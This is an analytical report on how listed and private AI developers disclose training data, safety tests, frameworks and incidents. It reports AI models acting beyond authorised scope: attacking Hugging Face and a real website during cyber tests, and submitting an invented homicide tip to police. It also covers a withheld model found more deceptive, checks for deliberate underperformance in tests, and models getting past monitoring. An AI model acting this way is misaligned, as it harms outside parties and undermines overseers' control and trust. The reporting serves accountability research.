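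A listed company also has to worry about how its shareholders will react to such cases. But the long-listed companies can afford to lose more. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so a settlement the size of Anthropic's would have equaled about five days of profit. The same payment could be a serious problem for a young private company. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. There is no sign in the data acquisition scores that fear of litigation has made listed companies especially secretive, since Google and Meta scored slightly higher than Anthropic.

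Developers also want to keep their methods from competitors. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their investment in computing as an advantage worth protecting, and note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. IBM, a listed company, earned all 34 points for disclosing the inputs to its Granite model, so neither copyright law nor a stock market listing makes disclosure impossible. However, IBM put the model's cost at $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards, and a rival would learn much less of value from how Granite was built than from how Gemini was.

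A stock market listing makes it harder for a company to hide the overall scale of its computing, because competitors can estimate from its quarterly capital spending how fast it is building data centres. A private company does not have to publish that figure. But a listed developer has just as much reason as a private one to withhold how much computing went into any one model.

The last common reason for withholding information is security, since a detailed description of a model or its defences might help someone steal it or get around its safeguards. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google both gave this reason for withholding some information. Yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point for that disclosure. If they can safely outline their defences, security is a weak reason for refusing to outline their training data. Security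 also has no clear connection with listing, because a good model is a target for theft whether its developer is listed or privately held.

### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries are meant partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

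Companies were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models since the duty began.

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 training-data summaries for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed 46 models whose required summaries it could not find. The lab grades each summary separately for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it).

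| Developer | Summaries found | Listed as missing | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |

(The grades do not cover 14 of these summaries, 12 of them Microsoft's, which the lab was still evaluating.)

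Of the publicly listed companies, Google has by far the most missing summaries of any developer, including ones for recent models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Microsoft has published the most. Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for older models, from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6. The tracker has summaries for its later models, most of which date from before the company was listed. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, so a company with none on it may not be fully compliant. For example, the list omits Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, although the tracker has no summary for it.

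The six companies' grades are close together and well below the highest. Small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got As for transparency. But Google's open-weight Gemma 4 received the same grades as its closed Gemini 3 Pro. The missing summaries include OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

These grades apply to a single document, not to everything a company has published about a model. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 received a D and an F, the worst pair of grades in the tracker, even though its technical report on the same model is unusually detailed. A copyright holder who read only the required summary would not have been well informed.

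OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page document dated the day before the system card, shows how much the template can add. OpenAI discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top ranges on the form, so the true figures could be many times higher. OpenAI also names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source and lists three earlier GPT models that generated synthetic data.

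The summary is also easy to misread. OpenAI answered "no" to a question about whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, which had not yet been released. But in the next box it answered "yes" to using data from its other products, including ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to users' settings.

OpenAI discloses least about the websites it took data from. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must publish a list of the sites from which they took the most data. OpenAI's answer describes types of site, such as patent archives, government resources and document-sharing services, without naming any. A newspaper or photographer could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had copied their work. The AI Accountability Lab notes that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply with the law, and that the companies could face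 fines.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to both listed and privately held developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state. They must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers and Partners, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The topics include where the data came from, whether copyright protects any of it and whether it contains personal information.

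xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that the law would destroy its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

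CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from a policy group that supports the law, objects that much of this supposedly secret material is personal data and copyrighted work that xAI obtained from other people. That is a fair criticism of a claim to own the contents, but it doesn't fully answer xAI's argument, because a company's choice and combination of sources can be a valuable secret even if it created none of them. Whether a high-level summary would reveal that secret depends on how much detail the state demands.

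Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law in March 2026, Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker notes in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, and by May it had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn a decision it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) put the opposing case, that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that laws like this one can loosen that control. CAIDP expected the court's opinion later in 2026. The law remained in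 force during the appeal, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, were already working to comply with it. xAI had brought its case and filed its appeal before SpaceX listed in June, so its resistance to the law began when it had no public shareholders to answer to.

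## Safety test results published with new models

Some developers that disclose almost nothing about how they built a model publish long reports on how it behaved in safety tests. OpenAI, for example, tied with Anthropic for the best result in the risks and mitigations categories of the 2025 FMTI among the five frontier developers. These categories cover the dangers a developer looked for, what it found, and its safeguards.

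| Company | Status when scored | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Private | 60% | 80% |
| Google | Listed | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | Listed | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | Private | 0% | 0% |

Both listed companies scored much lower here than Anthropic and OpenAI, although they scored slightly higher on training data sources. But xAI, which was also private, scored zero, so private companies had both the highest and lowest scores. The scores move in steps of 20 points, which suggests that each is based on very few questions. One good document could therefore raise a company's score a lot, and Google and Meta have both published much longer safety reports since Wan and colleagues did their scoring.

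### Late and missing cards in 2025

In the spring and summer of 2025, three developers released major models without a system card.

| Model | Developer and status | Released | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, listed | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI, private | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish one |
| Grok 4 | xAI, private | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, six weeks later |

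At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and the results of its risk assessments. On 2 April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week later.

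Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), when it eventually appeared, was short. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals. An AI governance expert called the card meagre, Fortune reported. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because a version retrained for, say, cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. Meta's Llama 4 card, published the same month, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

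Tying the full report to general availability also makes its timing depend heavily on how the company labels the model, and a model labeled experimental can already have a great many users. Google later revised the card and renamed the March version of the model from "Preview" to "Experimental", according to a footnote in the updated card.

Google's safety reports became fuller from November 2025, when it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it gives more information than earlier Gemini cards. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long.

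OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. This is partly reasonable, since a model weaker than its predecessors probably adds little danger. But the developer decides what counts as the frontier, and outsiders have no test results to dispute the decision with. OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6.2 in November 2026, using one card to cover both Astra, the most capable version, and Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as an efficient model for everyday work.

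xAI said it had tested Grok 4 internally but released the model without any safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted a week after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. It has sections on potential for abuse, on worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and on knowledge that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

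A year later the same thing apparently happened again, this time at a listed company. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 went on sale without a model card on 9 July 2026, four weeks after SpaceX's shares began trading, though this is one small news site's account. Grok 4.5 now has a model card. In April, xAI had written that it was assessing Grok 4.20's "safety profile", whereas SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities.

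Becoming part of a listed company evidently did not lead xAI to publish its model cards on time. The listing is unlikely to have caused the delay, because xAI also published the Grok 4 card late when it was private.

### The latest documents

The documents from 2026 are easier to compare, although the companies release models so often that a report soon describes an old version. Google published a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, about two weeks before Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced Carbon as the company's strongest model on 28 October. Carbon became available to the public on 10 November. Meta had reached Muse Spark 1.3 by 2 September, five months after the first Muse Spark, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

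The table below uses Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card*, and the November cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Status | Document and timing | Dangers covered | Biology |
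|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | Card for Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2, public within two days of the launch on 9 November 2026 | Biology, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment | Trial with expert teams; below the threshold for novel weapons |
| OpenAI | Private | Card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, published on launch day, 17 November 2026 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Rated High, the level below Critical |
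| Google | Listed | Report on Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026; selected partners got access from 30 September | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Tests against a critical capability level, and outside testing |
| Meta | Listed | Report on Muse Spark, which Meta described in a post on 8 April 2026 | Chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, loss of control | Remaining risk judged acceptable |
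| xAI | Private | Card for Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026 | Malicious use, loss of control, CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation | Section on CBRN capabilities |
| Microsoft | Listed | Card for MAI-Image-2, an image generator | Violent, gory and sexual images, among others | Not relevant to this model |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI now test for much the same dangers. All five cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have some test of whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. Google, which was listed, and xAI, which was private at the time, also tested for manipulation.

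The length of safety reports no longer separates listed companies from private ones as clearly as it did in 2025. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has more than 110, and the chapter on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card starts on page 71. Some of this material has little to do with severe danger, such as the interviews in Meta's report in which staff asked the model for feedback on its own training.

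The conditions of a test can matter more than the number of tests. xAI offers Grok 4.20 in a single-agent mode and in one where several copies of the model work together, but it ran its evaluations in the single-agent mode unless it stated otherwise. Someone planning an attack could presumably choose the multi-agent mode. When Meta added a similar feature, it repeated its tests in all three areas of severe risk and published the results separately. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the new mode did not move the model into a higher risk category.

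SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports safety test results from the final version that customers use, unless it notes an exception. These are more informative than results from an earlier version, because further training can change how a model behaves.

### How each company reports on biology

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 come partly from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by a writer who covers most major system cards, quotes the main figures:

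- No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
- 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth task, said they could not have finished in time without the model.

Anthropic also reported that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for a model's ability to help develop novel chemical or biological weapons.

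Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but objected that Anthropic had not explained what result would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious gap, because readers can see that 15 days is more than 8.4 but can't tell whether the limit is 20 days, 100 days or no particular number. Anthropic gives a lot of evidence, but that evidence doesn't fully determine its judgement.

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant a model could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical threats, and Critical meant it could help experts create dangerous new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests that bear on each level, so readers can see which tests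 OpenAI considered relevant to which conclusion and can more easily criticise its reasoning.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon devotes about twelve pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google describes how someone might misuse the model and tests it against a "critical capability level", the point at which the company thinks a model could add substantially to the danger. It then reports on testing by outsiders. Google also examines whether the model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, in which case a low score would not be reassuring.

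Estimating how much harm an attack would do is harder still. Google DeepMind admits in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because so few such attacks have happened. All the developers face the same problem.

Meta judged that Muse Spark, as deployed within its Meta AI assistant, presented an acceptable level of residual risk, meaning the risk left over once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's rating of High instead describes what its model can do. A very capable model behind strong safeguards could earn both ratings, so they don't show that Meta's model is safer. Meta's judgment also depends on where people use the model. If Meta released the weights, as it did with Llama, users could remove many of the safeguards and the company would need to assess the risk again.

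xAI describes its method and results for CBRN in the Grok 4.20 card, in a section on what it calls dual-use capabilities. It keeps these apart from its tests of malicious use. The distinction is a useful one, because a model may know how to culture a pathogen and still refuse to explain it.

Microsoft is hard to compare with the other developers. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* introduces MAI-Thinking-1 as the company's medium-sized flagship reasoning model. Its scores include 97.0% on a mathematics competition and 52.8% on a programming benchmark, according to IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI Models Explained*, which traces the figures to the developers' own model cards. These scores show how useful the model is but provide little evidence about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

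Microsoft's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, tested MAI-Image-2 for violent and sexual images. Microsoft focused on the safeguards in its finished products, so its results, like Meta's, depend on those safeguards. Another in-house model, MAI-Vision-1, had no model card of its own by July 2026, according to *MAI (Microsoft)* on the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

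Anthropic's lead in biology dates back to at least July 2025. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison published that month by the Future of Life Institute, counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, spread over 16 pages. They included a trial of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, and attacks on the model by outside experts. The institute called the level of detail high for Anthropic and moderate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies gave numbers and compared their models with other models or with people.

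### Testing by outsiders

The companies publishing these results have an interest in releasing their models, so outside checks matter. Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 has sections on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also names AISI, as well as Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. AISI examined both the model's behaviour and how well people could catch misbehaviour by monitoring it.

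Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation. A listed company can evidently let outsiders test an unreleased model, even if doing so might affect its share price.

An outside test of a model covers less than an outside review of the company's whole argument that the model is safe. Anthropic has allowed both. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some parts removed, the company argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument's eight numbered claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

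METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

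This endorsement is much weaker than it first appears. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the endorsement stops applying as they improve, and Anthropic has released two new versions of Mythos since the one the report mainly covers.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, since details of how a model got past monitoring could help others do the same. But only a reviewer with access to the private material could tell readers whether the omissions made the monitoring look better or worse.

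Anthropic was private at the time of this review. There seems to be no similar public review for Google, Meta or Microsoft. Google's report on Argon contains a long assessment of loss-of-control risks, the closest match to the section METR reviewed, but the report's sections on independent testing are in the chapters on misuse. One company's decision to allow such a review is weak evidence about private companies in general, and xAI apparently allowed nothing similar during its three years as a private company.

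METR's work at Anthropic also shows how an outside estimate can help critics challenge a company's own conclusion. On 5 November 2026, four days before the launch of Mythos 5.2, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, and he could use METR's estimate to support his case.

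Google and OpenAI reached different conclusions about their own models. Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. The companies use different definitions, so their conclusions may not conflict. Without an outside estimate like METR's for Google and OpenAI, it is difficult to know how much of the difference comes from the models.

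### Models that a company holds back

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so they have no occasion to publish one for a model they decide not to release. This can leave the public with very little information about the models that worried their developers most.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

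OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave a general reason, while the press described the behaviour. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving that confirmation and reason, since it could have blamed a technical delay. But other developers can't learn from a short statement how large the problem was, which tests revealed it or whether it might affect their own models. The GPT-6.2 card, which came out seven weeks later, has a chapter on how OpenAI used the two new models internally, but those are models it went on to release.

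Google faced a milder version of the same choice and announced its decision. On 30 September it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, and it gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Announcing a restriction like this hurts a developer less than announcing a failed test, because it also advertises how powerful the model is.

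Anthropic's risk report can cover systems that the company uses only internally, because it is not tied to a particular launch. It also includes notes on how Anthropic treats unreleased models. A regular report of this kind would have been a suitable place for OpenAI to describe GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What an outsider can check

Counting pages and tests can mislead, because a long card may inform readers no better than a short one and may bury the important parts. Even people who read these documents for a living skip some of the material. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that its reviewer skipped parts of the 319-page card that had changed little from earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observed that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong, but looks exactly as one would expect.

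The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that a reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the risk that remains. If any of these steps is missing, even a candid and detailed model card may leave the reader relying on the company's judgement. The essay applies this standard to documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so its examples include both listed and private companies.

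Anthropic's biology section reports measurements well, but it is weak in explaining how they lead to its conclusion because it gives no clear limit. OpenAI makes this reasoning easier to follow by sorting its tests by level. The summary of Meta's report clearly concludes that the remaining risk is "acceptable", but that tells readers little until they work out what Meta would accept.

Some of these tests are easier for outside researchers to repeat than others. Some of the biology questions that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 came from LAB-Bench, a largely public benchmark, so another researcher could in principle run them again. A trial with human experts is much harder to repeat, and the details of the most dangerous tasks are secret for good reason.

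Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to check test results. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but has strong protections against misuse in biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser ones, but organisations must apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An independent researcher would therefore need Anthropic's permission to check the biology results. Meta now publishes far more about its safety tests, but its results have become harder to check. Researchers could test Llama 4 on their own computers without asking Meta, but they cannot do this with Muse Spark because Meta has not released its weights.

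Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added dated notes to its public change log. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and cautioned that observing no failures did not prove the model reliable. The timing matters because a test written before training might have influenced how developers trained the model, which affects how much weight the results deserve. The card did not include this information at launch, when most people would have read it.

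## Safety policies, incident reports and whistleblower protection

A developer's test results mean more if it decided beforehand how it would respond to a bad result. All six companies have published these decisions in their safety frameworks, but the frameworks differ in how precisely they define danger thresholds and whether they name the person who decides.

### The six frameworks

| Developer and status | Framework | Main dangers covered | Who decides on release | Audit |
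|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | CBRN weapons, sabotage, automated AI research; the second document adds cyberattacks and manipulation | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Outside review of procedures, about once a year |
| OpenAI, private | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse the decision | Outside audits of security controls |
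| xAI, private | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Not stated | None described |
| Google DeepMind, listed | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The "appropriate governance function" | None described |
| Meta, listed | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, loss of control | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | None described |
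| Microsoft, listed | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025, since updated) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit |

The first five rows draw on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, whose evidence predates xAI's listing. The institute did not grade Microsoft, so the last row describes the framework as Microsoft first published it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company has since updated the framework to address loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

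Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second framework, written largely to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that the company's two documents together describe its practices but may define catastrophic risk differently. In Anthropic's compliance framework, a large-scale harm can start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, while the company's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" only for extremes such as threats to human existence.

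Other companies use different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google distinguishes severe harm from significant harm without giving figures for either.

These figures define the harm a company wants to prevent. Readers also need to know what test result would make it act, but most companies describe this in words instead of numbers. xAI, however, sets numerical limits on benchmark scores for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. Meta uses benchmark results to classify some cyber risks but publishes no performance thresholds for chemical and biological ones.

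Yet xAI does not tie its limits to specific safeguards, and it reserves the option of releasing a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risk a benchmark has identified. The institute's reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A numerical limit that requires no action constrains a company less than a vaguer threshold that someone has to rule on.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. Anthropic's chief executive makes the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve it.

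Google's framework does not make clear which internal body could stop a release independently of the company's executives. Meta's framework names its decision-makers but does not give the board any stated power over releases. Microsoft is clearer about who has authority over releases, as one might expect of a listed company, given such companies' long experience of formal oversight and audits. Google and Meta, though also listed, are less clear than OpenAI and Anthropic were as private companies. xAI, also private, was the least clear of all.

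### Weaker promises to pause

Earlier versions of the frameworks from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are still public. The Future of Life Institute compared the versions and found that four of the companies had weakened or dropped promises to stop.

| Company and status | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private | 2023: pause training or delay release if safety procedures fell behind | 2026: delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
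| OpenAI, private | 2023: release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | 2025: halt development at the Critical level until safeguards are ready, with room to adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, listed | 2024: "would put on hold" development or release | 2025: "may involve" a hold, then no promise |
| Meta, listed | 2025: stop development at the Critical level and do not release at High | 2026: develop or release with mitigations |

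Two of these companies were listed and two were private, so listing status does not explain the retreat. Competition is a more likely cause, and Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to rivals in their new conditions. Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, so stopping alone could be counterproductive. This argument has some merit, because the public may be no safer if the most careful company stops and the others carry on. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop. The institute's reviewers warned of a "collective race to the bottom".

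The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios noted, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its lack of neutrality matters when judging its grades, but anyone can check the changes in wording.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each came out in favour of making it possible to slow down or halt work on the most advanced models. The head of Google DeepMind has also said that he would back a halt. All three positions depend on other companies stopping too, under verifiable terms.

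Some of the same revisions added commitments to disclose more. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with an outside review if the report covers highly capable models and omits important information. Meta promises to publish a report with each frontier model on its tests, safeguards and reasons for release. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements in response to a rival, it would have to acknowledge this publicly. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a company's decision to continue, but have weaker commitments to hold it to.

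In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. The institute's finding does not cover Microsoft, so it does not show whether that promise remains in the later update.

Despite its weaker written commitment, OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it improved its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

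Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules just as a model first reached their highest level. New evidence is a good reason to revise a framework, but a company can also use a revision to avoid a limit it is about to reach. Readers can tell which happened only if they can compare the versions and see the reasons for each change.

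### Incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

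Anthropic's disclosure came on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of its models' actions and described four incidents in tests built by the same partner. It told all the affected parties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

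The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which partly explains the attacks. But Anthropic also reported that when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic judged that the models had stayed within the exercises, had not tried to hide evidence, and were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. It published the transcript, so outsiders can dispute this judgement.

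Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, described unintended actions on real websites, including exploiting flaws in outside servers and accessing data that sites charged for. In the best-known case, which did not involve hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages on 18 July when this happened, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

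Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The company had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The police said that their system had flagged the tip as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

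Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. Publication took another 11 days. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, but a legal reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference.

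The October report came out about six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the company also disclosed incidents to investors in its S-1. Anthropic was still private but preparing to list, so it is hard to attribute its openness to being either private or listed.

### What the other companies have published

eWeek reported that Meta had also disclosed incidents during its evaluations. xAI has published explanations of some of Grok's failures. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the company apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. Those posts were already public, so xAI was explaining an incident that many people had seen. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic had found it.

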